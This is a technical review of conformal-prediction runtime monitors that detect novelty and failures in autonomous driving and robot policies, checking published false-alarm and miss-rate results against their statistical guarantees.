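The autoencoder's two false alarms amount to 8% of the normal drives, compared with 0% to 2% in the original study. The samples are small and the training data differed, but one would expect a higher rate on new drives if the original thresholds were tuned on the test drives.

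The bound for the new detector applies to each window. A drive of about 120 images has about 115 windows, so ε = 0.01 would allow more than one false-alarm window per drive on average. The detector raised no false alarms in 26 drives, which is much better than the theorem guarantees, although the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is still 11% per drive.

The new detector also had an average delay of zero, but this is weaker evidence of fast detection than it seems. Its training images had rain settings from 0 to 10, but only rain above 20 counted as novel, so the rain had already been outside the training range for a while when the delay measurement began.

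The same autoencoder method that caught 2.3% of foggy windows in *CODiT* caught all 27 foggy drives here. Part of the difference is that one alarm anywhere in a drive counts as catching it. But if the AUROC figures are comparable, that can't explain all of it, because AUROC for fog was 0.52 in the earlier paper and 0.96 in this one. The trained networks, the foggy images or the way of calculating AUROC must also have differed. An evaluation of one team's detector may therefore not apply to another team's version with the same name.

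The compressed-code detector had a different threshold problem. Its score separated snow from normal driving almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but it missed all 27 snowy drives because its threshold was too high. A conformal threshold on each image could have prevented this failure.

### What simulated weather can show

In a simulator, researchers can change one condition and keep everything else the same. *CODiT* used image-editing software to add fog, snow and darkness to the same 27 normal drives, so the difference in scores can't come from traffic, speed or route. Researchers also know exactly when each change begins, which is hard to establish for real weather.

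A detector tested on edited images may react to the editing rather than to the simulated weather. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and real rain leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road. Software may reproduce these effects poorly and add artefacts. A useful control would be to run normal drives through the same software with an edit too slight to matter, and check whether alarms stay rare.

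Weather is only one kind of novelty. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish four kinds of shift. Heavy rain is an example of covariate shift, where the images change but the correct distance for a given image does not. In concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed. A detector that uses only images can't detect this. In the third kind, the frequency of each answer changes. In the fourth, the inputs for a given answer look different, as when a vehicle is an unfamiliar size. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this fourth kind by putting a bicycle in front of a braking system trained only on cars. The car crashed into the bicycle. Their detector and the autoencoder both raised alarms in all 27 such drives.

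Simulations also can't establish how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic, because simulated normal driving is much less varied than real driving. Evidence from bad weather on real roads is also scarce in related work. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses conformal methods for detecting objects such as pedestrians and other vehicles, and found only one aimed at adverse driving conditions. Coverage for that method was reported over all conditions together, so good results in clear weather could have hidden a failure in fog.

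### Real images and a real car

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detectors on recordings from a car driven by Ford. They trained and calibrated on a single drive along motorways and bridges in cloudy weather, using 3,556 images for training and 889 for calibration. At seven images a second, that is less than 11 minutes of driving. The test used 50 normal and 50 novel episodes of 20 seconds each. There were no false alarms, and no setting missed more than one novel episode.

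All 50 novel episodes came from a single drive through a residential area in sunshine. The light, the buildings and the type of road all changed at once, so the detector may have responded to any of them. The episodes also share one day's conditions, so they are far from 50 independent examples of novelty. The experiment shows that the detector can tell these two recordings apart, which is much easier than noticing that a familiar road has become dangerous.

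Yang and colleagues used a small race car that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with reflected light. The neural network controllers had learned to steer in simulation, where they never crashed. In the real world, reflective walls made some readings disappear, so the car could mistake a wall for open space. Of the 236 test runs, 55 ended in a crash.

Nobody had labelled which lidar scans were abnormal, so the researchers measured how well novelty alarms predicted crashes. Depending on the settings, the detector raised an alarm before 75% to 91% of crashes, and between 18% and 41% of its alarms came in runs without a crash. The autoencoder detector predicted 86% of crashes, but 77% of its alarms came in runs without a crash.

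An alarm in a run without a crash is not necessarily a false alarm in the conformal sense. The scan may have been unlike the simulated data, and the controller may have coped anyway. The calibration set contained 4,000 scans from only ten runs, and the settings allowed a false-alarm probability of 0.1% or less per window. Because the real scans differed from the simulated ones throughout, the experiment had no clearly normal runs on which to check that figure.

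## Robot experiments that calibrate on whole successful runs

In the race-car tests, the conformal bound applied to short windows of lidar scans, but the researchers wanted to know whether a whole run would end in a crash. Several robotics teams removed this mismatch by treating each run as one example. Their robots fold towels, push chairs and stack blocks. A policy, which is a network trained to imitate human demonstrations, chooses the robot's actions. Each team records M successful runs and sets the threshold so that a new successful run will probably finish without any alarm.

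These teams want to predict or detect failures, so they count an alarm as false whenever the run succeeds, even if the scene was new to the robot. If a detector correctly flags a box as unfamiliar but the robot closes the box anyway, the alarm counts as false. A missed detection is a failed run without an alarm.

### One score per run

Let δ be the tolerated probability of any false alarm during a successful run. The simplest procedure is as follows.

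1. Record M successful runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Score every time step of each run, and keep only the run's highest score.
3. Let k be δ(M + 1) rounded down. Set the threshold at the k-th highest of the M stored scores.
4. In operation, raise an alarm as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

A run triggers an alarm if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks. The probability of any false alarm during the run is therefore at most k/(M + 1), which is at most δ.

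With M = 19 and δ = 0.05, k is 1, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs. A new successful run exceeds it with probability 1/20, or 5%. This target requires at least 19 runs. With 18, k is zero and the detector can never raise an alarm. Using the highest score as the threshold anyway would give a false-alarm bound of 1/19, or 5.3%, with 18 runs and 1/11, or 9.1%, with ten. With 50 runs, k is 2 and the bound is 2/51, or 3.9%.

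A 5% rate per run is far stricter than a 5% rate per image, because it means that at least 95% of successful runs contain no false alarm. The guarantee is still marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 independent calibration runs, about one team in seven would get a detector with a false-alarm rate above 10%. A team that wants 90% confidence that its own detector's rate is below 5% needs 45 runs.

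### Dependence within runs and between them

Correlation between scores within a run no longer affects the guarantee, even if each score is nearly identical to the one before. This is because the proof uses only the highest score from each run and the ranks of those M + 1 scores.

The runs themselves must still be exchangeable. If a team records all its calibration runs in one afternoon, the runs share the same lighting, camera position and gripper wear, and runs from the following week may differ in all three. The sun-glare example has the same problem, with drives instead of days.

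The guarantee also covers only runs that succeed. If all runs are independent draws from the same conditions, the successful ones are too, so discarding the failures doesn't invalidate the guarantee. But once an alarm has stopped a robot, researchers can't tell whether the run would have succeeded. To measure the false-alarm rate, they have to let the robot continue after an alarm or compute the alarms afterwards from recordings.

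A detector whose score is just the elapsed time also satisfies the false-alarm bound. A run's highest score is then its length, so the threshold is roughly the length of the longest successful runs. This detector catches every failure in which the robot keeps running well past that time, but only after a successful robot would have finished. A high detection rate therefore means little without the time of detection.

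The stopwatch comparison matters for STAC, an early detector of this kind from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The policies it monitors plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few, and plan again, so successive plans overlap. At each step, STAC samples many possible plans and measures how much their distribution has changed in the overlap, assuming that a robot about to fail keeps changing its plan. It adds up these changes over the run, so the total never falls and its final value is also its highest. Laxhammar and Falkman required the same property of their scores for ship tracks.

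A cumulative score also grows with the length of the run. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that cumulative scores worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, and concluded that these scores detect failures mainly by the length of the run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, reproduced STAC on a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg. The task took 151 steps on average, but STAC raised its alarms after an average of 352. When they replaced its constant threshold with a time-varying one, the average alarm time fell to 119 steps.

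### Constant thresholds and time-varying bands

A constant threshold must exceed the highest score of nearly every successful run, so it is insensitive when scores are normally low. Suppose successful runs score about 2 while the robot reaches for an object and about 8 while it grasps the object, normally varying by up to 2 either way. With a constant threshold near 10, a score of 6 during the reach raises no alarm, even though no successful run scores that high at that point.

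Functional conformal prediction treats the whole sequence of scores as one curve and builds a band that changes over time. Only the band's upper edge is used as the alarm threshold. To build the band, the method splits the successful runs into two groups.

1. From the first group, compute the mean score μ(t) at each time step t, and a scale s(t) that describes how much scores usually vary at that step.
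2. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ(t))/s(t) over the whole run.
3. Let h be the k-th highest of these values, with k computed from the size of the second group.
4. Raise an alarm when the score at time t exceeds μ(t) + h × s(t).

Step 2 again reduces each run to one number, so the same rank proof applies. In the example, the threshold would be near 4 during the reach and 10 during the grasp. However, only the second group counts towards the minimum number of runs. A 5% target needs 19 runs in that group, plus the runs used to compute the mean.

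Taking the 95% quantile of the scores separately at each time step limits the false-alarm rate per step, not over a whole run. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. Correlation between steps lowers this figure, but the method doesn't guarantee that it stays at or below 5%.

The curves must also have the same length, but successful runs finish at different times. One solution is to pad the shorter runs by repeating their last score. This preserves the bound because the same padding rule applies to every run, including the new one. A padded score may cross the threshold after the robot has finished, but that never causes a real alarm, so the actual false-alarm rate may be lower than the calculated one but not higher.

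Padding affects which runs raise alarms. Late in the band, most of the curves are repeated final scores from robots that have already finished. A slow robot that is still grasping then may look abnormal, even if it goes on to succeed. If the second group contains such runs, they raise h and make the detector less sensitive at every time step. In the chair-pushing data that Römer and colleagues used, runs lasted 8 planning steps on average and 22 at most, so ten calibration runs provide very little information about the last few steps.

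A band also assumes that successful runs follow a similar timetable. If the robot in the example begins its grasp early, its score of 8, which is normal for grasping, exceeds the threshold of 4 set for reaching. Römer and colleagues describe a robot that grasps an object on the second attempt, which delays every later step. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) uses a constant threshold because a change of scene can alter the robot's speed.

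### New scenes in simulation

The false-alarm bound stops applying when the robot faces a scene unlike those in the calibration runs. Agia and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation where two mobile robots close a box. They calibrated every detector on 50 successful runs with familiar boxes, aiming for 5% false alarms, then changed the size and proportions of the box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with changed ones.

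| Score | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, changed boxes | Failures caught, changed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the policy's image features | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance in CLIP image features | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Closest match between successive plans | 3% | 73% | 100% |
| Variance of planned actions | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| STAC | 6% | 7% | 99% |

All five false-alarm rates were close to the target on familiar boxes, but they did not predict how the detectors would perform on the changed ones. The first two scores measure how far an image lies from those in the calibration runs. They correctly flagged every changed box as new, but this made them useless for detecting failures, because they would have stopped the robot in every run on these boxes that was going to succeed. The variance score fell in the new scenes and missed most of the failures.

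STAC's low false-alarm rate on the changed boxes is an empirical result about this task, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it elsewhere. STAC can also miss failures in which the policy consistently carries out a wrong plan. In simulations designed to produce such failures, it caught only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. The combination caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. Either component can raise the alarm, so STAC's bound doesn't cover the combination. Agia and colleagues also state that their approach "does not provide formal guarantees on detecting failures", and that such a guarantee would require data from failed runs.

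Römer and colleagues combined scores in the opposite way. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when two scores exceed their thresholds at the same time. One score measures how unfamiliar the policy's image features are, and the other measures how widely its sampled plans are scattered. The combined alarm cannot occur more often than either score's alarm would alone, so the bound on their false-alarm rates also applies to it.

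The tests covered three simulated and two real tasks, with 50 calibration runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table gives averages over the five tasks and ten values of δ from 1% to 10%, so the average target was 5.5%.

| Threshold | Covered by the bound? | False alarms | Failures caught | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 13% | 59% | 45% |
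| Band | Yes | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Separate threshold at each time step | No | 35% | 91% | 30% |

The paper's main results use the last row. Römer and colleagues chose that row and the number of steps over which to add up the scores because they gave the best combination of accuracy and early warning on these same tests. Results on new tasks would therefore probably be somewhat worse.

Even the first two rows exceed the target by a factor of two to three. One reason is that most of the test runs had changed objects or positions. According to the published success rates, this was true of about 60% of the successful simulated runs and all of the successful real ones. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the unfamiliarity score on the same runs, which probably made the thresholds too low. They acknowledge that the proof requires separate runs for each step, and suggest that separating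 them might bring the false-alarm rate closer to the target. It is impossible to tell from the published averages how much of the excess comes from each cause.

When either score alone could trigger the alarm, the constant thresholds produced false alarms in 57% of successful runs. In familiar scenes, the rate would have been at most the sum of the two scores' bounds, which is 2δ, or 11% on average.

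Calibration can still work after the scene changes. Xu and colleagues tested their detector, FAIL-Detect, on four simulated tasks in which the camera suddenly moved up by 10 centimetres during the run. The most consistent of the several scores they tried, logpZO, uses a generative model to estimate how improbable the current observation is. For the faster of their two kinds of policy, they built the bands from about 750 to 990 successful runs per task, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. They report that bands calibrated without the camera movement still worked well with it. But even with the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, so the false-alarm and miss rates added up to about 48 percentage points.

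### New tasks for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions, so one model can attempt many tasks. When calibration runs come from a mixture of tasks, the false-alarm bound holds only on average over that mixture. If the overall false-alarm rate is 3.9% and all the false alarms fall on one of ten equally common tasks, that task's false-alarm rate is 39%.

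Lee and Har monitor such a model by making four copies with small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the planned actions of all five versions differ. For each group of ten simulated tasks, they set a constant threshold from 50 successful runs, with δ = 0.05. They then apply it unchanged to 6,000 runs in which objects had moved, the surroundings had changed, or the objects looked different. They state that the guarantee covers only successful runs in the original conditions.

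Lee and Har report an average balanced accuracy of 76%, so the false-alarm and miss rates again added up to 48 points. They don't report the two rates separately, but the published figures sometimes narrow them down. In one group of tasks with moved objects, balanced accuracy was 61.3%, so the false-alarm rate was 22.6 points below the detection rate. Lee and Har mark every case in which the detector caught under 40% of failures or gave false alarms in over 60% of successes. This case is unmarked, so its false-alarm rate was between 17% and 60%, against a target of 5%.

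Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested the harder case of tasks missing from the calibration data. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, reads the internal features of the vision-language-action model. They trained it on runs labelled as successes or failures, so that the highest score in a failed run would exceed the highest score in a successful one. The score therefore requires failure data, but the threshold is a band calibrated only on successes. They averaged their results over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are very lax for a working robot, since at 20% one successful run in five could have a false alarm.

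They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, and a weighted accuracy, which weights those shares by how common failures and successes are. If the success rate is known, these two figures determine the false-alarm rate. The table gives rough estimates of that rate for a model called π0 on ten long simulated tasks, assuming its overall success rate of 84.2% applies to both familiar and new tasks.

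| Detector | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 6% | 7% | 85% |
| SAFE-MLP | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| logpZO | 14% | 32% | 68% |
| STAC | 19% | 36% | 34% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 51% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14% | 55% | 82% |

The two SAFE detectors are classifiers trained on the same labels, but they treat every step of a failed run as a failure. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's features lie from their usual values, relative to how much they normally vary.

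On familiar tasks, all six estimates are below the average target of 20%, as the theorem predicts. On new tasks, four of the six are well above it. This contrast holds even though the exact numbers depend on the assumed success rate. If the policy succeeded on 70% to 95% of new tasks, the estimate would be 50% to 68% for Mahalanobis distance and 4% to 8% for Hide-and-Seek.

Park and colleagues write that exchangeability holds "approximately" on new tasks, and they support this with graphs in which successful runs score low on both old and new tasks. It would be more accurate to say that their particular score transfers well. The false-alarm rate on a new task can exceed δ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of run scores on the new and old tasks. That bound may well be small for Hide-and-Seek's scores, but it must have been large for Mahalanobis scores on the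 same tasks. The experiment is good evidence that training on labelled failures can produce a score that transfers, but a team can't know from successes on old tasks whether its own score will.

### Hardware tests with few runs

Recording runs on a real robot is slow, so calibration sets are small. Xu and colleagues used a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. Their target was again 5%, which requires 19 successful runs to set the width of the band. In five of their eight hardware configurations, they had between 12 and 18. With 12, even a band set by the most extreme run has a false-alarm bound of 1/13, or 7.7%. Changing the target between 1% and 10% had less effect on hardware than in simulation, which they attribute to the small number of runs. Once the target is below the lowest bound the sample can support, reducing it further doesn't raise the band.

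One new scene had a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and the other had a green towel instead of the white and grey ones from training. With bands calibrated only in the original scenes, most of the scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. That may be a reasonable standard for a robot working near people, but it has to be part of the definition of success before the test, because otherwise any false alarm could be relabelled as a correct one.

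Their remedy was to recalibrate on successful runs from the new scene. This restores the bound for that scene, if the team can collect enough successes there. Each test of the recalibrated bands had only 20 runs, 9 to 18 of them successful. A detector that raised no false alarms in nine successful runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

The other hardware tests have the same problem. Agia and colleagues calibrated STAC on ten successful runs of a robot pushing a chair under a table. In testing, STAC raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs and detected eight of ten failures. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.3% to 45% for the false-alarm rate and 44% to 97% for the detection rate. Römer and colleagues, who reused these recordings, classify all 20 test runs as out-of-distribution, so the one false alarm doesn't test the conformal guarantee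 either.

Römer and colleagues also had a robot fold a rope into a pretzel. With the threshold that has no guarantee, FIPER raised false alarms in three of the ten successful runs (30%). The paper reports a standard deviation of zero for this rate, but that only measures how much the result changed when they retrained the detector with different random seeds and tested it on the same runs. It doesn't include the uncertainty from having only ten runs, and three false alarms in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 7% and 65%.

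Lee and Har had enough calibration data for their target. They used 20 successful runs in which a robot arm put a green cup in a box, so the threshold was the highest of the 20 scores and the bound on the false-alarm rate was 1/21, or 4.8%. But they used a black cup in all 50 test runs. Their detector's balanced accuracy over the 30 successes and 20 failures was 82.5%, which means it raised zero, three, six or nine false alarms. The false-alarm rate on the new cup could therefore have been as low as 0% or as high as 30%, even before allowing for the small sample. A simpler score based on unfamiliar features did better, with either one or four false alarms. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task.

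Park and colleagues tested Hide-and-Seek on a real robot arm with two sets of tasks. On new tasks, its balanced accuracy was 91% in one set (false-alarm and miss rates totaling 17 points) and 97% in the other (totaling 6 points), again averaged over targets of 15% to 25%. For comparison, on the chair-pushing task, FIPER reached 96% using the threshold without a guarantee, and STAC combined with the vision-language model reached 95%.

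A team needs 59 successful runs in a new scene, all without an alarm, to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate there is below 5%. Recalibrating a constant threshold for that scene takes only 19 successful runs.

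## Calibrating on recorded failures to bound missed detections

Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms but leaves the miss rate unbounded. A team that has recorded failures can calibrate on those instead to bound the miss rate. Let m be the highest miss rate the team will tolerate.

1. Record N unsafe runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Give each run one score, which is higher if the run looks more dangerous.
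3. Let k be m(N + 1) rounded down. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the N scores.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when a score reaches the threshold.

If a new unsafe run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the detector misses it with probability k/(N + 1), which is at most m, by the same rank argument as for false alarms. This bound assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones, so it is consistent with the earlier impossibility results, which allowed any kind of novelty.

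With 25 recorded failures, the smallest miss rate the team can enforce is 1/26, or 3.8%. A limit of 1% requires 99 failures. With fewer, the detector can guarantee that limit only by raising an alarm on every run.

The procedure does not limit false alarms. If the score is a random number, a detector that misses 5% of failures also raises an alarm on about 95% of safe runs.

### Close approaches and failed grasps

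*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies this procedure to a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to come too close. A network forecasts how other road users will move, and the score depends on the predicted distance to them, with those ahead counting as closer than those to the side. A case is unsafe if the true distance later falls below a fixed limit, so the recorded failures are close approaches rather than crashes.

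The main test used 20-second recordings from Boston and Singapore, with one trajectory taken from each recording to keep the examples independent. Calibration had 50 to 70 unsafe cases available. Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within its bound, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. Shuffling the recordings before each split makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the miss rates mainly confirm the theorem. The low false-alarm rate is more informative because no theorem guarantees it.

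In a second test, a neural network predicted whether a simulated gripper would pick up an object, and an unsuccessful pick counted as a failure. With a 5% limit on misses, the detector missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful picks. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's prediction with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90–95%. They don't give the number of failed picks they used for calibration.

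They also prove a limit for small samples. Any rule that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most m must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − m(N + 1), where N is the number of recorded failures. With nine failures and a 5% limit on misses, the false-alarm rate is at least 50%, however good the score is.

### Faults that trigger a fallback

A monitor that takes over control changes the run it is monitoring, unlike a warning light, which leaves the driver in control. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies this with a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A fault is an estimate that is wrong by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres. The monitor's score is the reconstruction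 error of an autoencoder, and an alarm makes the aircraft brake to a stop without using the camera.

Each faulty run contributes one score, taken at the first time step with a fault. If the monitor raises no alarm up to and including that step, it has missed the fault at that step, so a bound on misses there also covers the whole run. Correlation between images doesn't affect the argument. An alarm at the first fault is still in time, because the controller always has a fallback plan from the previous step.

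Keeping a plan ready changes how the vehicle moves. In a related simulation, a drone slowed down before crossing a road until it was certain to be able to land safely on the other side. Calibration runs with an ordinary controller would therefore reach different states, and their faults might have different scores. Sinha and colleagues' bound accounts for this by adding the total variation distance between the calibration faults and the deployment faults, but nobody can calculate that distance without further assumptions.

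To solve this, they collect the calibration runs with the controller they intend to deploy and a supervisor that has access to the aircraft's true position. The supervisor triggers the fallback at the moment of the first fault. If the mix of weather and other conditions also stays the same, a deployed run unfolds as it would have under the supervisor until the first alarm or fault.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the extra term is then zero, which isn't quite right, because early alarms remove some runs before they reach a fault, and those runs probably had high scores. The overall probability of a fault without an alarm is still bounded, because every missed fault would also have occurred under the supervisor with a score below the threshold, and calibration limits how often that happens.

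The logs of a deployed system can overstate the monitor's miss rate. Suppose 100 runs would have reached a fault under the supervisor. The monitor stops 90 of them early, catches five at the moment of the fault and misses five. It has missed 5% of the 100, as guaranteed, but the logs will show ten faults, five of them without an alarm. Recalibrating on those ten would be a mistake, since they are the faults hardest for the monitor to detect.

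The experiment used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing, all with weather from the same mix. A 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 faults among the 100 calibration runs. The measured miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even at 5%. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The other stops were unnecessary, even where the camera's estimate was faulty.

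### Failures that a person labels

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person decides what counts as a failure by watching simulated quadcopter flights and stopping any that look unsafe. The state at which a flight stops becomes a recorded failure. The detector raises an alarm when the quadcopter's current state is close to a recorded failure and far from the states of safe flights.

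The method uses the same failures to compute the score and to calibrate the threshold. It measures the distance from each recorded failure to its nearest neighbour among the others, and sets the threshold from the ranked distances. An exact conformal procedure would also compare each recorded failure with the new state, which could only shorten those distances. Without that comparison, the threshold is the same or larger, so the detector raises at least as many alarms and the miss bound still holds. All 25 failures therefore count towards the bound. When Feldman and colleagues calibrated standard classifiers for comparison, they had to reserve ten of the 25 for calibration, which raises the smallest enforceable miss rate to 1/11, or 9.1%.

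In the first test, a planner guided flights among obstacles it had no information about, and 52% of the flights crashed. Each of 20 trials calibrated the detector on 25 crashes and tested it on 500 flights. On average, the share of flights that crashed without an alarm stayed below m times the crash rate, as the theorem predicts.

The second test used a quadcopter that steers by camera through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Each calibration used 30 of the stopped flights, which allows a limit on the missed-detection rate as low as 3.2%, and left 15 for testing. The average missed-detection rate stayed below the limit for all the image features tried. False-alarm results for both tests appear only as curves. In the second test, a simple statistical compression of the images gave fewer false alarms than features from CLIP,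 a large pretrained network.

Using the detector to improve the planner is another intervention that can undo calibration. When Feldman and colleagues made the planner avoid the flagged region, the crash rate fell only from 52% to 32%, and the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of obstacles. Because the planner avoided the flagged region, these crashes all happened outside it, so a detector calibrated on the earlier crashes could not detect them.

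A better method left the planner unchanged until an alarm, then steered towards the path of an earlier safe flight. This reduced the crash rate to 14% over 50 flights, with m set at 10%. The bound limits crashes without an alarm to an average of at most 5.2% of flights, but it doesn't limit crashes after an alarm, when the backup has taken over.

### Variation between calibrated detectors

All these miss bounds are marginal. If a team sets the threshold at the lowest of 25 independent failure scores, the miss rate averages 3.8% across possible calibration sets, but there is a 28% chance that the team's own detector misses more than 5% of failures and a 7% chance that it misses more than 10%.

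*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a simple simulated problem. A failure occurred when the sum of a visible number and a hidden one passed a threshold, and the predictor saw only the visible number. Conformal predictors with a 5% limit on the miss rate stayed within it on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

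Luo and colleagues argue that users need not worry much about this variation, because the variance of the miss rate across their trials was very low. At a limit of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, but that is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, which is large relative to the limit. Part of this spread presumably comes from small test sets. The average miss rate is a reasonable guide for a single driver, who may never meet two dangerous situations, but a manufacturer that installs one threshold in a whole fleet needs to know the miss rate of that threshold.

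Farid and colleagues use PAC-Bayes, which gives a bound that holds with a stated confidence over training sets. It trains a probability distribution over neural networks and bounds the average error of networks drawn from it. One version bounds the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. For a drone avoiding obstacles, using 20,000 simulated environments, the bound on the combined error rate was 12.8%, and the rate measured in simulation was 10.1%. In a harder setting with hidden obstacles, the figures were 15.4% and 12.5%.

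They also flew a real drone 15 times in each setting. Whenever the predictor stopped a flight, they repeated it with the predictor switched off to see whether the drone would have crashed. The predictor caught all 11 crashes and raised three false alarms. With only 11 crashes, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

High confidence doesn't always require so much data. Farid and colleagues need thousands of environments partly because their bound covers a network trained on the same data. If the score is fixed beforehand and the failures are independent, 45 failures are enough for 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, the same number as for a 5% limit on false alarms. Luo and colleagues' formula for high-confidence bounds would require 461 failures for the same result because it relies on a general inequality that is very loose for rare events.

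### Certifying both error rates

A team with both normal runs and failures can use the normal runs to set a lower limit on the threshold, which controls false alarms, and the failures to set an upper limit, which controls misses. If the lower limit is below the upper one, any threshold between them satisfies both bounds. Otherwise, the score can't meet both targets with the available data. But a team that deploys the detector only when the limits are compatible is selecting favourable calibration sets, which marginal bounds don't account for.

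*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Its detector reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model. A failure counts as detected only if the alarm comes by the time the robot's mistake becomes apparent, a moment that another AI model identifies from video.

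1. Choose a maximum false-alarm rate, a minimum early-detection rate and a confidence level, here 90%.
2. List candidate thresholds, in this case 181.
3. For each candidate, count the successful calibration runs with an alarm. Calculate the probability of so few if the true false-alarm rate were at the maximum.
4. Count the failures without an early alarm, and calculate the corresponding probability for the detection target. Keep the larger of the two probabilities.
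5. Starting from 40 places in the list, test the candidates in order and accept each one whose probability is at most 0.0025. Stop each sequence at the first candidate that fails. The strict limit, 0.1 divided by 40, keeps the total chance of accepting a bad threshold below 10%.
6. Use the accepted threshold with the most early detections. If there is none, abstain.

The procedure accepts a threshold only if its calibration results beat the target rates by a wide margin. With 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm target of 20%, the threshold can raise at most six false alarms (7.5%). With 100 failures, the threshold must detect about half of them early to certify an early-detection rate of 35%.

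Podolinsky and colleagues tested 14 splits of a set of simulated tasks, each with 66 to 90 successful runs and 92 to 120 failed runs for calibration. They compared Learn-then-Test with conformal thresholds set from the highest score in each successful run. The table shows average results on new runs of familiar tasks and on tasks that were not in the training or calibration data.

| Threshold | Divisions with a threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Early detections, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Early detections, new tasks |
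|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, targets of 20% and 35% | 7 of 14 | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |
| Conformal, 20% false alarms | 14 of 14 | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Conformal, 10% false alarms | 14 of 14 | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |

On familiar tasks, Learn-then-Test met both of its targets in all seven certified divisions. The conformal threshold kept false alarms below 20% in only 57% of divisions, but its false-alarm rate averaged 19%, and a marginal guarantee covers only the average. On new tasks, where neither guarantee applies, Learn-then-Test met the false-alarm target in 71% of the certified divisions and the detection target in 57%. The conformal threshold met the false-alarm target in 21%.

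Podolinsky and colleagues present this as evidence that their guarantees hold up better when the tasks change. A simpler and likely explanation is that Learn-then-Test's extra margin absorbed some of the change in conditions. A stricter conformal target would have done so too. In the last row of the table, a conformal threshold with a 10% target performs almost the same as Learn-then-Test with a 20% target, on both familiar and new tasks. The comparison is rough because the Learn-then-Test averages leave out the divisions where it abstained.

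Abstaining is an advantage because the team learns before deployment that its detector and data can't support the targets. At a false-alarm target of 10%, Learn-then-Test certified none of the 14 divisions. However, the 10% error allowance applies to all attempts, including those that end in abstention. If the procedure certifies half the time, up to a fifth of its certificates could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

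The certified rates are also far too weak for a safety system. The highest early-detection target in the results was 65%, and it came with a false-alarm target of 50%. Podolinsky and colleagues set each detection target to the highest value that at least half of the divisions could support. Their experiments with a real robot had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration. Even with no false alarms in 14 runs, the certified false-alarm rate could be no lower than about 35%.

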